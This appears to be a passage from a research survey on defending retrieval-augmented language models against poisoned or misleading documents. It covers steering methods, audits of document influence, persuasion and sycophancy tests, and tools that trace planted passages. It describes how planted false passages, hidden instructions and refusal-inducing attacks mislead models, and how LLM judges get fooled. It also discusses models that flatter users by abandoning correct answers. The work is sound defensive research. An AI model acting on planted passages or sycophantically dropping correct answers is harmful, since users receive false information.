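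Combining too many edits also reduced their benefit. Given a coherent false paragraph, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off three raised it to 0.24, but with ten it was only 0.14. Each edit changes the input to later heads, which can change what they do.

Li and colleagues designed JuICE (short for Just Run Twice) around these two findings. It selects only heads whose effect keeps the same sign across every type of conflict, and needs just four examples to find them. The model then runs once without changes while JuICE saves those heads' outputs. In a second run, JuICE adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so one edit cannot distort the adjustment that another head receives. The table gives Gemma-2B's accuracy, averaged over six kinds of fact:

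| Method | No false text | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE's heads, single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

JuICE recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the false text, but the test covered simple facts such as capitals and official languages. Its recovery was less complete in Lou and colleagues' comparison.

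### Steering the output instead

Before editing a model, an operator might tell it to be sceptical of its context. In *When Context Misleads* (August 2026), Jin, Yang and Chen told five models that the context might be misleading and that the factually correct answer took priority. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of NQ-Swap questions correctly without documents, but 42.0% with misleading passages and the warning. On CounterFact, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 36.0%.

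Their alternative, intent-guided decoding, leaves the activations alone and adjusts the probability of each next word. It compares three versions of the prompt: the user's own, one that tells the model to follow the context, and one without the documents. The adjusted probability is

p(final) ∝ p(user) · (p(context) / p(memory))^λ

A negative λ favours memory and a positive one favours the context. Treat "Cook" and "Altman" as single words, and suppose these are their probabilities (the numbers are invented):

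| Next word | User's prompt | Context prompt | Memory prompt | Relative weight at λ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 / √4 = 0.30 |
| Altman | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 × √4 = 0.60 |

"Cook" was twice as likely as "Altman" before the adjustment and is half as likely after it.

The method sets λ separately for each word. It makes no change while the context and memory prompts give similar probabilities, and intervenes more strongly as those probabilities diverge. The direction depends on which prompt gives the more confident prediction and on what the user asked for. If the user asks to follow the document, λ initially favours the context, because someone who wants to know what a contract states needs the contract's answer even if it is false. As a shortcut, the method replaces the whole answer with the one from memory if several memory prompts agree on it and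 the user's own prompt does not favour the context's answer.

With the instruction to be sceptical, intent-guided decoding raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 42.0% to 77.0% on NQ-Swap and from 36.0% to 89.4% on CounterFact. When the context was correct, accuracy fell by 3.4 to 6.4 points. The method needs probabilities from five prompts for each word, because it averages three prompts to get the memory-based probabilities. Using only one of those three lowered average accuracy under misleading context from 73.7% to 54.5%.

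### Trust is not truth

All these methods control how much the model relies on its context, but none of them checks whether the context is true. Lou and colleagues showed this in a control experiment, where they built further vectors from passages that agreed with the model's memory and from irrelevant passages. These vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector from false passages, with cosine similarities of 0.88–0.90. On ParaConflict, the vector from false passages raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, while the vectors from agreeing and irrelevant passages raised it to 72.6% and 74.0%. Much of the effect therefore comes from the contrast between having a passage and not having one.

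Much of the field also wants to steer models the other way, towards the context. Researchers usually worry that a model will ignore a good document and invent an answer, so they count following the context as success. Lou and colleagues report that steering towards the context raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on RGB, a test of retrieval. The RGB items they used contain deliberately false passages, and the model scores a point for repeating the false answer. In one example, steering changed the model's answer about who won the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. On a poisoned corpus, the same 20-point gain would be a rise in the attack success rate.

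KPI's jump from 0.7% to 79.3% can be read in the same two ways, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues say they assume the model should follow retrieved evidence. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train small controls that strengthen or weaken the layers thought to store facts, and reward answers faithful to the context. They acknowledge that the model's own knowledge can help when the evidence is insufficient or unreliable.

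### When leaning on memory pays

Like any fixed rule about trusting documents, steering towards memory has a break-even point. Consider only questions where the context and the model's memory disagree, and let p be the share of these in which the context is wrong. Suppose that steering raises accuracy by g when the context is wrong and lowers it by l when the context is right. The average change in accuracy is

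p · g − (1 − p) · l

This is positive only if

p > l / (g + l)

For illustration, suppose that steering raises accuracy from 30% to 60% when the context is wrong and lowers it from 80% to 60% when the context is right. Then g is 30 points, l is 20, and the break-even value of p is 20 / 50, or 40%. In 1,000 such conflicts, the result would be:

| Context wrong in | Answers gained | Answers lost | Net change |
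|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of conflicts | 30 | 180 | −150 |
| 40% of conflicts | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 70% of conflicts | 210 | 60 | +150 |

Steering that is always on also affects questions without a conflict. Let c be the share of questions that have a conflict, and n the loss of accuracy on the rest. The condition becomes

p > (l + n · (1 − c) / c) / (g + l)

If one question in ten has a conflict and steering lowers the score on the other nine by two points, the break-even value rises from 40% to 76%, because the small loss applies to most questions.

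The value of g also depends on what the model knows. Lou and colleagues' gain of 23 points for Llama comes from questions the model could answer from memory. If it knew the answer in only half of the conflicts with a wrong context, and steering did nothing for the rest, g would be about 12 points. For questions about a company's private files, g would be close to zero. They did not measure the loss l, because they tested no cases in which the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong.

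Jin and colleagues tested both correct and misleading contexts, so their averages allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. Here the simple rule applies to all questions, and p is the share whose context is wrong. For Qwen2.5-14B, intent-guided decoding gained an average of 43.9 points on the three sets with misleading contexts and lost 4.8 on the three with correct ones, so it breaks even when about 10% of contexts are wrong. For the other four models, the break-even share is between 5% and 14%. These estimates are probably too favourable to the method, because the gains and losses come from different questions and the models knew far more of the facts in the misleading sets.

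Even 5% would be a high rate of poisoning across a whole service. If ten questions in 10,000 had a misleading context, the averages for Qwen2.5-14B imply about four extra correct answers and 480 lost ones. But almost every context may be wrong for the few questions an attacker targets. A fixed setting for the whole service lowers accuracy for ordinary users to provide protection that only those questions need.

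### A switch that detects false context

The obvious remedy is a detector that turns steering on only when it helps. Suppose that the detector fires in a share t of conflicts with a wrong context and a share f of conflicts with a right one. Steering then pays if

p · t · g > (1 − p) · f · l

A detector that recognises disagreement but not falsehood fires as often on true but surprising documents as on false ones, so t equals f and the two cancel. It would avoid the side effects on questions without a conflict, but the break-even share of wrong contexts among conflicts would stay at 40% in the example above. To lower that share, the detector has to separate false documents from true but surprising ones. With t at 80% and f at 5%, the share would fall to 4%.

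Most existing methods for deciding when to steer don't detect whether a document is false. Intent-guided decoding and conflict-detecting probes respond to disagreement between a model's memory and its context. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) uses a probe to find questions on which a model is likely to give an outdated fact, and steers more strongly as the probe's confidence rises. The models kept 85–99% of the answers that steering was meant to leave unchanged. *GAPS* (2026) steers each neuron only if its current value looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour. Using this method against poisoning would first require examples that show how a model's activations differ between false and true documents.

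*TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) switches between two steering vectors when an assistant reads its stored notes. One makes the model adopt a note that concerns the question, and the other makes it keep its own answer when the note concerns something else. Always steering towards the notes scored 0.780 on the paper's combined measure, below the 0.811 for notes with no steering. The complete system, which also includes small edits to the model's weights, reduced the rate at which Qwen3-8B applied a note to the wrong subject from 39.2% to 7.5%. But the switch depends only on whether a note is relevant, not on whether it is true, so steering would make the model more likely to adopt a planted false note about the right subject.

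RevPRAG's classifier comes closer to what a defence needs, since it is trained on both poisoned and clean answers and produces its result early enough to turn on a steering vector. However, its value of f is unknown because it has not been tested on true but surprising documents.

No published study appears to have used a poisoned corpus to test a detector that switches steering on. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* gives an overview of poisoning defences and detectors that includes no steering method. NQ-Swap and similar sets are a limited substitute because they supply altered passages directly, without a retriever or an attacker who adapts to the defence. A proper test would include genuine updates, which the monitors' tests also lacked, and questions that the model cannot answer from memory. On those questions, even a perfect detector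 should make the system search again or decline to answer, because steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

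## Behavioural experiments and audits of how far documents move a model

Before operators install a steering vector, a filter or any other defence, they need to know how easily documents change their model's answers. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this, because a model that answers wrongly after reading a false document may have been wrong without it, and one that answers correctly may be ignoring all its documents. Behavioural experiments separate these cases by changing the documents and comparing the answers. Most of these experiments don't need the model's weights, so researchers can run them on commercial models.

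### Changing one sentence

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed a single statement in a document and counted the result only on questions that the model could already answer:

1. The model answers each question without documents. Only the questions it gets right count towards the result.
2. The researchers take a passage that supports the right answer and edit the statement that contains it. In their invented example, a sentence that places the founding of the Aster Institute in Northbridge now places it in Southbridge.
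3. The model answers again with the edited passage among its documents.
4. The answer counts as misled if it matches the planted answer and not the right one.

The misleading rate measures how often a model gives the planted answer after reading misleading documents, counting only the questions it answered correctly without documents. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly without documents, and then gives the planted answer on 160 of those 800, its misleading rate is 160/800, or 20%.

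Each model read the passages under two instructions. The strict one made the documents the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The soft one let the model use the documents but asked it to prefer its own knowledge where they conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows five of the 15 systems on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| System | Misled, soft | Misled, strict | Accuracy with unedited passages, soft | Accuracy with unedited passages, strict |
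|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% | 93.6% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.4% | 22.5% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0% | 38.3% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
| Search-R1 | 41.3% | 49.6% | 84.2% | 83.0% |

The strict instruction raised the misleading rate for every system, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three question sets. This is unsurprising, since the systems were instructed to behave this way. An operator might still accept the higher misleading rate to stop a model from inventing answers, but on TriviaQA the strict instruction made no consistent difference to accuracy with unedited passages.

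A separate test on 500 questions looked for the benefit more directly. It included questions that two small models got wrong without documents, and measured how often genuine passages put them right:

| Model | Errors corrected, soft | Errors corrected, strict | Misled, soft | Misled, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 70.4% | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 73.0% | 54.2% | 63.8% |

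The strict instruction did clear harm and had no measurable benefit. Softening it is therefore an easy improvement for anyone who controls the system prompt, at least for questions about well-known facts.

Search-R1 is one of four search agents in the test, all trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. Even with the soft instruction, these four gave the planted answer on 36–40% of TriviaQA questions on average, compared with 8–13% for the seven commercial models. Their training may have taught them to trust search results, but they also differ from the commercial models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

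### Errors that appear even with genuine documents

Zhou and colleagues' measure counts only errors that match the planted answer. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) counted any wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly without documents. The experiment gave the models three passages for each of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o had answered 74 of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B had answered 49.

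| False passages out of three | GPT-4o, correct answers lost | Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The most surprising result is in the top row, where GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers when all three passages were genuine. It lost 42 when all three were false. Without the all-genuine condition, researchers would have attributed all 42 losses to the false passages. The genuine passages came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some were noisy or incomplete.

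Yigit-Sert scored the confidence of each answer's wording from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.607 points higher on average with three false passages than with three genuine ones. Since the maximum score is 2, its wrong answers with genuine passages must have averaged less than 0.4, so most of them were hedged. Its wrong answers with false passages were typically confident, so the error counts alone understate the harm those passages did. The study is small, though, and one person assigned all the confidence scores.

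### Measuring a shift before the answer changes

A document can bring a model close to a false answer without changing what it writes. One more document might then be enough. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, measure this movement with the targeted persuasion score:

score = (distance from the target without the context) − (distance from the target with it)

The distance depends on the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. Suppose that a model rates a film from 0 to 9, and the target is the top rating. The distance is then the average gap between the model's possible ratings and 9, divided by 9 to keep it between 0 and 1. A favourable review might change the probabilities like this (the numbers are invented):

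| | Rating 2 | Rating 4 | Rating 6 | Rating 8 | Distance from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the review | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | (0.65 × 7 + 0.35 × 5) / 9 = 0.70 |
| With the review | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.45 × 7 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.15 × 1) / 9 = 0.50 |

The score is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, although the most likely rating is 2 in both cases. A negative score would mean the review had pushed the model away from the target.

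Names have no such scale, so they can be scored more simply, by the rise in the probability of the target answer. If a planted passage raises the probability of "Tim Cook" from 0.01 to 0.40, the score is 0.39, even if the model still answers "Sam Altman". In that case, the attack success rate would count the attack as a complete failure.

Nguyen and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen2.5 nine positive reviews and one negative one, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. The score showed that the negative review had more influence in the first or last place than in the middle, but the models' written ratings showed no such pattern.

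Position also mattered in RAG-Stress, which moved the edited statement within its passage. With the strict instruction, the average misleading rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% when the statement came near the end, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A closer check on two models confirmed the difference between the end and the middle, but not between the beginning and the middle.

The score requires the model's output probabilities and a finite list of possible answers, and Nguyen and colleagues calculated it only from the first word or part of a word. It suits multiple-choice questions and ratings much better than a paragraph of advice.

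### Resistance and stubbornness

A model can score well on all these tests by never changing its answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models changed a factual answer in response to the user with how often they did so in response to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or the output of a tool.

| Model | Changed its answer for the user | Changed its answer for a trustworthy source |
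|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user. But it also kept its answer in most cases where a better source contradicted it, including cases where it should have changed. In a RAG system, such a model would be hard to mislead with poisoned documents, but accurate documents would also have trouble updating its answers.

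Even a test that uses correct answers can fail to show whether a model has checked the work or just approved it. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student gives a correct solution to an engineering problem and then insists that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 76.0%. Working alone, they solved 95.0%, 86.0% and 64.5% of the problems, so all three approved some solutions to problems they had failed to solve. Checking may be easier than solving, but a habit of approving any worked solution would produce the same result.

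A test of poisoning defences needs true corrections to measure whether a model accepts corrections. The benchmark in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* uses passages that are false by design, so a model with a perfect score for updating would also accept every planted fact.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a better pair of measures: how often a bare objection from the user turns a right answer wrong, and how often evidence turns a wrong answer right. It presents the evidence once in neutral form and once as the user's own claim, which shows whether the model responds to the content or to who said it. As the title indicates, training against sycophancy can reduce useful changes of answer along with harmful ones.

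### Training on both kinds of argument

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), a different group from those behind PRA-RAG and RevPRAG, built this pairing into both a test and a training method in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. Their test, DuET-PD, starts with a multiple-choice question. The researchers then argue over three turns for a wrong option if the model answered correctly, or for the right one if it didn't. They ask the question again after each turn, but keep this check out of the conversation history. The arguments use six techniques, such as citing evidence, quoting experts or appealing to emotion, as well as plain repetition.

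Tan and colleagues tested nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, since superseded. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions, GPT-4o answered 55.85% correctly at the start and 27.32% after three turns of misleading argument. The second figure is a share of all the questions, including those GPT-4o first got wrong, although Tan and colleagues describe it as the share of cases in which the model kept its correct stance. GPT-4o kept about 49% of its initially correct answers.

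Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97% of its correct answers and accepted 99% of true corrections, so it was agreeing with nearly everything. The difference between the two rates, a rough measure of judgement, was 2 percentage points for Llama and 34 for GPT-4o, which accepted 85% of corrections. Simply repeating a claim misled the small open models about as effectively as any argument. Adding evidence and logic raised the rate of misleading the two GPT models by about eight percentage points.

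The researchers tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one in each pair more likely. They compared two sets of training pairs. The resist-only set trained the model to reject misleading arguments. The holistic set also trained it to accept true corrections. In a third approach, they did no further training and instead prompted the model to be cautious, accept correct information and resist the rest.

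| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: correct answers lost | Knowledge: errors corrected | Safety: correct answers lost | Safety: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only DPO | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Resist-only training made the model reject nearly all misleading arguments, but it also made the model resist corrections, because it had mostly learned not to change its answers. Anyone who tested only misleading arguments would have chosen this version, and a RAG system built on it might ignore documents that correct its mistakes.

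Holistic training raised accuracy after misleading arguments from 4.2% to 76.5% on the safety questions, but only from 1.3% to 9.9% on the knowledge questions, where the model still gave up almost three-quarters of its correct answers. One likely reason is that the right answer to a safety question is the safe option, which a model can learn to recognise. To answer a knowledge question, it has to know the fact, and Llama knew the answer to only 37% of them. The true and false arguments also used the same techniques and opening sentence, so their form did little to show which was true.

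Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, show how much the result of such training depends on the model. They argued with six models over four turns, then compared an instruction to keep correct answers with training on 400 examples of the model's own failures. The table gives the share of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one:

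| Model | Original | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

For both Llama models, adding one sentence to the prompt increased resistance more than the training did. However, Huang and colleagues did not test true corrections, so GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% could come from the same refusal to change answers that resist-only training produced in Llama. They also asked models to state their confidence with each answer, expecting this to strengthen resistance, but it weakened resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

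These experiments put the arguments in the user's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on search results. Each result mixed genuine evidence with misleading material, such as a false summary, outdated information or a hidden instruction. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct and complete answer that adopted none of the misleading material, −1 if it adopted any or failed to search, and 0 otherwise.

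Training raised the share of answers that met the full standard only slightly, from 22.5% to 25.5% when fixed rules assigned the rewards and to 26.5% when another language model did. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Training did not make the model less likely to obey hidden instructions, which it obeyed in 14 of 275 cases before training and in 16 or 18 afterwards.

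The low starting score is partly due to the scoring method. The original model gave a correct and complete answer 85% of the time, but the scoring program also searched its reasoning for forbidden phrases, so a model could fail for repeating a false claim while considering it. String matching can similarly count an answer that rejects a false claim as a successful attack.

### Five documents that predict forty-five

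Accuracy is not a useful measure when a question has no single right answer and every document is legitimate, as with the posts about remote work that changed Llama 3.2-3B's advice. When Usman gave the model the same balanced set of 50 posts in different orders, its decisions hardly changed.

Testing every model on every decision with a long set of documents is expensive, so Usman looked for a short test that would predict the result. The counterfactual evidence audit uses two mirrored sets of five posts. One favours the office and the other favours remote work, with the same balance of mild and strong opinions and of calm and heated language. After reading a set, the model makes six decisions, on subjects such as the company's work policy, its spending on offices and where it should hire. Each decision has three options, which score 0 (office-centred), 1 (hybrid) or 2 (remote-centred). The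 shift is

Δ(k) = (1/n) · Σ [Y(office, s) − Y(remote, s)]

Here k is the number of posts in each set, Y(office, s) is the score of the model's decision after the office-leaning set in repeat s, and the sum runs over all n repeats. A negative Δ means the decisions followed the posts, and zero means the two sets led to the same average decision.

The prediction is that 45 other posts will cause about the same shift as the five (Δ(45) ≈ Δ(5)). Of the 45, 35 lean one way and ten are neutral. The audit flags a model as susceptible on a decision if Δ(5) is at least 0.20 in either direction.

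For Granite 4, a small open model, Usman measured a shift of −0.95 on the decision about work policy. Several combinations of choices give this average, so the ones here are invented to show the calculation. Suppose the model recommends a remote-first policy in all 20 repeats after the five remote-leaning posts, and hybrid work in 19 repeats and remote-first in one after the five office-leaning posts. Nineteen repeats would then contribute 1 − 2 = −1 each and the last would contribute 2 − 2 = 0, giving a shift of −19/20 = −0.95. The audit therefore flags this pair of model and decision, and predicts a shift of −0.95 with 45 posts. The measured shift was −1.00, so the error was 0.05.

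Usman fixed the method in advance and tested it on three model families held back for this purpose: Granite 4, LFM2.5 and Apertus. With six decisions each, they gave 18 pairs of model and decision:

| | Shift of at least 0.20 with 45 posts | Smaller shift with 45 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the audit | 9 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the predicted and measured shifts was 0.855, where 1 would mean that the audit ranked all 18 pairs correctly. The average error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for predicting no change. A stronger baseline, which used the average shift for each decision in four other model families, had an error of 0.369. The audit therefore measures something specific to the model, not just which decisions are easy to influence.

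The audit missed four of the 13 susceptible pairs, three of them in Apertus. Apertus barely moved on team design after five posts (−0.05) but moved by −0.35 after 45. On performance reviews it moved by +0.35, away from the view in the posts. The audit also predicted the wrong direction for one of the nine pairs it correctly flagged, LFM2.5's decision on office spending, where it predicted +0.20 and the result was −0.30.

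The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because only five pairs could have produced one. An audit that wrongly flagged 45% of resistant pairs would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the five.

### Where the prediction weakens

In the main test, the model saw the 45 posts as a social media feed, five at a time, and reacted to each. A RAG system gives the model all its documents at once, so Usman repeated the test with the same posts in a single file. Across seven model families, the models that moved most with the feed tended to move most with the file (correlation 0.750, p = 0.033). The correlation between movement after five posts in the feed and movement after all 45 in the file narrowly missed statistical significance (0.631, p = 0.071), which could easily happen with only seven families even if the relationship is real. Usman recommends an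 audit that presents its five posts in the same way as the RAG system, which would be a fairer test.

The file test also included a balanced selection, with 20 posts on each side and five neutral ones. The models' decisions still differed from those they made with no posts, with the average distance ranging from 0.12 to 0.48 on the two-point scale. Balancing the retrieved documents removes the slant towards one side, but the documents still influence the decision.

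The results for newer commercial models are harder to interpret. Usman tested three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) inside OpenAI's Codex agent. With 45 posts, none of their 18 shifts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest were −0.40, for Sol and Luna on performance reviews. Yet five posts often had a large effect. Luna's shifts with five posts were between 0.65 and 0.75 in size on all six decisions. On work policy, its shift fell from 0.65 with five posts to 0.05 with 45.

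The audit still ranked the Codex results well, with a correlation of 0.951, but the threshold used for the open models did not suit them. It would have flagged all 12 decisions by Sol and Luna, though only three shifted by at least 0.20 with 45 posts. The test cannot show whether the model, its training or the surrounding Codex software reduced the effect. It also gives a reason to worry about short contexts, since an ordinary RAG system retrieves about five documents, not 45.

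All of this evidence comes from one topic and 100 synthetic posts. Gemma 4-e4b, which was also tested in the earlier experiments, wrote the posts, and no human checked that the two sides were equally persuasive. The open models were mostly small. A hospital or a bank would need to write mirrored documents for its own decisions and repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or the prompt. It would also need to run the full test on some pairs that the audit did not flag.

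A large shift is not necessarily a fault in the model, but it shows an operator where the retriever needs the most care.

### Warnings

The simplest defence against a biased selection is to warn the model about it. Usman preceded the 45 posts with a warning that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one viewpoint, and asked the model to judge each claim on its merits. The average shift fell by only 0.025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.281). OLMo 3's shift shrank noticeably, from −1.017 to −0.842, but three of the seven models moved slightly further than they had without the warning.

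Warnings have worked better against false facts. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of models that debate a question before answering. When every model in the group had read a false passage, one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The warning added up to 18 points when the group voted and up to 28 when it had to reach a consensus. When the models had read a true passage or none, the warning changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. A separate model that checked for unsupported claims before the vote did not help.

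The two results are compatible if a warning works by making the model rely on what it already knows. A model that has read a false fact may already know the true one, whereas a model warned that the 35 posts it read in favour of the office are a biased sample still hasn't read the missing posts. This would also explain why the soft instruction in RAG-Stress, which names the model's own knowledge as the alternative, made a consistent difference. A warning is only a partial defence even against false facts. With Jin and colleagues' sceptical instruction, Qwen2.5-14B still had less than half of its usual accuracy.

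A warning can also lower a model's credibility ratings without changing its actions. *Beyond Belief* (2026) asked models to rate the credibility of false information, then gave them tasks in which they could act on it. A short warning lowered the ratings on Gemma-2-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, and longer messages with worked examples of misinformation had no consistent advantage. But models sometimes acted on information they had rated as untrustworthy, and lower ratings did not reliably prevent harmful actions. For an assistant that can send emails or make purchases, it is therefore more useful to test whether a warning changes its actions than whether it changes its ratings.

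## Tracing a wrong answer back to the documents that caused it

Filters, monitors and warnings all let some misleading documents through. Once the operator learns that a user got a wrong answer, they can use the question and the answer to trace the documents that caused it, then remove those documents and look up where they came from.

Every method described here needs someone or something to notice the wrong answer first, usually a user who presses a feedback button. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also lists fact-checking systems, attack detectors and developers who test the system.

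### Asking a model about each passage

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in April 2025, was the first tracing system for RAG. It works in a loop:

1. The retriever returns the top five passages for the reported question.
2. A language model reads each passage with the question and the wrong answer, and judges whether the passage tries to lead to that answer. Its prompt tells it to ignore whether the answer is true.
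3. The program sets aside every passage that gets a "yes" and retrieves again from the rest of the corpus.
4. It stops when five passages have received a "no".

Suppose an attacker has planted seven passages that name Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive. The program catches five in the first round. In the second, it retrieves the other two along with three clean passages, and in the third it finds two more clean ones, which ends the loop. If it had checked only the five passages behind the original answer, the remaining two planted passages would have moved up into the top five.

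Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three question sets. It classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. The planted passages were easy to find again because they contained the target question.

Removing the flagged passages cut attack success from 100% to zero on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and to 6–12% on HotpotQA. But accuracy on Natural Questions rose only to 52–56%, because removing false passages doesn't give the model the correct information. Zhang and colleagues then added a marked, correct passage for each reported question and used the system prompt to tell the model to trust the marker, which raised accuracy to 96–100%. This requires the operator to already know the right answer, and the model would also trust a planted document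 that copied the marker.

### Scores instead of a verdict

The judge in RAGForensics is a language model that reads hostile text, so the text can mislead it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), the same team with two new members, demonstrated this in *Who Taught the Lie?* by running RAGForensics against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 61–80% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and 54–87% on HotpotQA. After it removed the passages it caught, the attacks still succeeded on 55–97% of questions across five question sets.

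Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies on scores:

1. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and takes the passages in groups of five. The model answers from each group separately. The search stops once half of the groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer.
2. Each passage in these groups gets three scores. One is its similarity to the question. Another is how well a small stand-in model predicts the question's words after reading the passage. The last is how well that model predicts the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.
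3. The program converts each score to a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then takes the mean of the three.
4. It splits the passages into two clusters and accuses the one with the higher scores.

If five planted passages rank at the top, the first group produces "Tim Cook" and the second doesn't, so the search covers ten passages. A planted passage with standardised scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 has a responsibility score of 1.2. A news article about OpenAI might score 0.3, 0.2 and −1.1, which gives −0.2. (These scores are invented.)

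Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on 15 attacks in all. In the main tests, with nine attacks and five question sets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean passages as planted and missed at most 1% of planted ones. Removing the flagged passages cut attack success to 1% or less. Each case took 1.3–2.2 seconds on a server with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

RAGOrigin's evaluation also used passages that contained the target question. Kumar and Sahaym found it in all 500 poisoned passages they checked. Matching the question directly raises a passage's result on two of RAGOrigin's three scores. The third score, based on the wrong answer, depends less on this match. Used alone on Natural Questions, it still missed at most 1% of planted passages, but it wrongly flagged 8–15% of clean ones under the attacks that push a false answer. The repeated question may therefore help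 RAGOrigin mainly to avoid false positives. Testing RAGOrigin on poisoned passages that omit the question would settle this.

### Searching a long context in groups

Both systems assess each passage separately, which can fail when passages cause a wrong answer only in combination. For example, one planted passage might mention a false claim beside the true one, while another instructs the model to accept the false one.

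Leaving out one passage at a time, as ZKIP does while answering, fails when several passages are each enough to cause the wrong answer. In the tests in the TracLLM paper (June 2025), this approach found only 24% of the planted passages on Natural Questions.

TracLLM handles both cases with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among the members of a team. It adds passages to the context in a random order and records how much each one raises the probability of the wrong answer. It then repeats this with other orders and averages each passage's largest gains. Doing this for every passage separately would take about n × e model calls for n passages and e orders.

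TracLLM reduces the number of calls by scoring groups of passages. It keeps the best groups, cuts them in half and scores the halves. Suppose there are 64 passages, of which numbers 11 and 50 are planted, and the program keeps two groups per round. For simplicity, let each score take one call, which measures the probability of "Tim Cook" when the model has only that group:

| Round | Groups scored | Groups kept |
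|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16, 17–32, 33–48, 49–64 | 1–16, 49–64 |
| 2 | 1–8, 9–16, 49–56, 57–64 | 9–16, 49–56 |
| 3 | 9–12, 13–16, 49–52, 53–56 | 9–12, 49–52 |
| 4 | 9–10, 11–12, 49–50, 51–52 | 11–12, 49–50 |
| 5 | 11, 12, 49, 50 | 11, 50 |

The search takes 20 calls, while testing each passage separately would take 64. Doubling the number of passages adds one round, so 1,024 passages would need 36 calls instead of 1,024.

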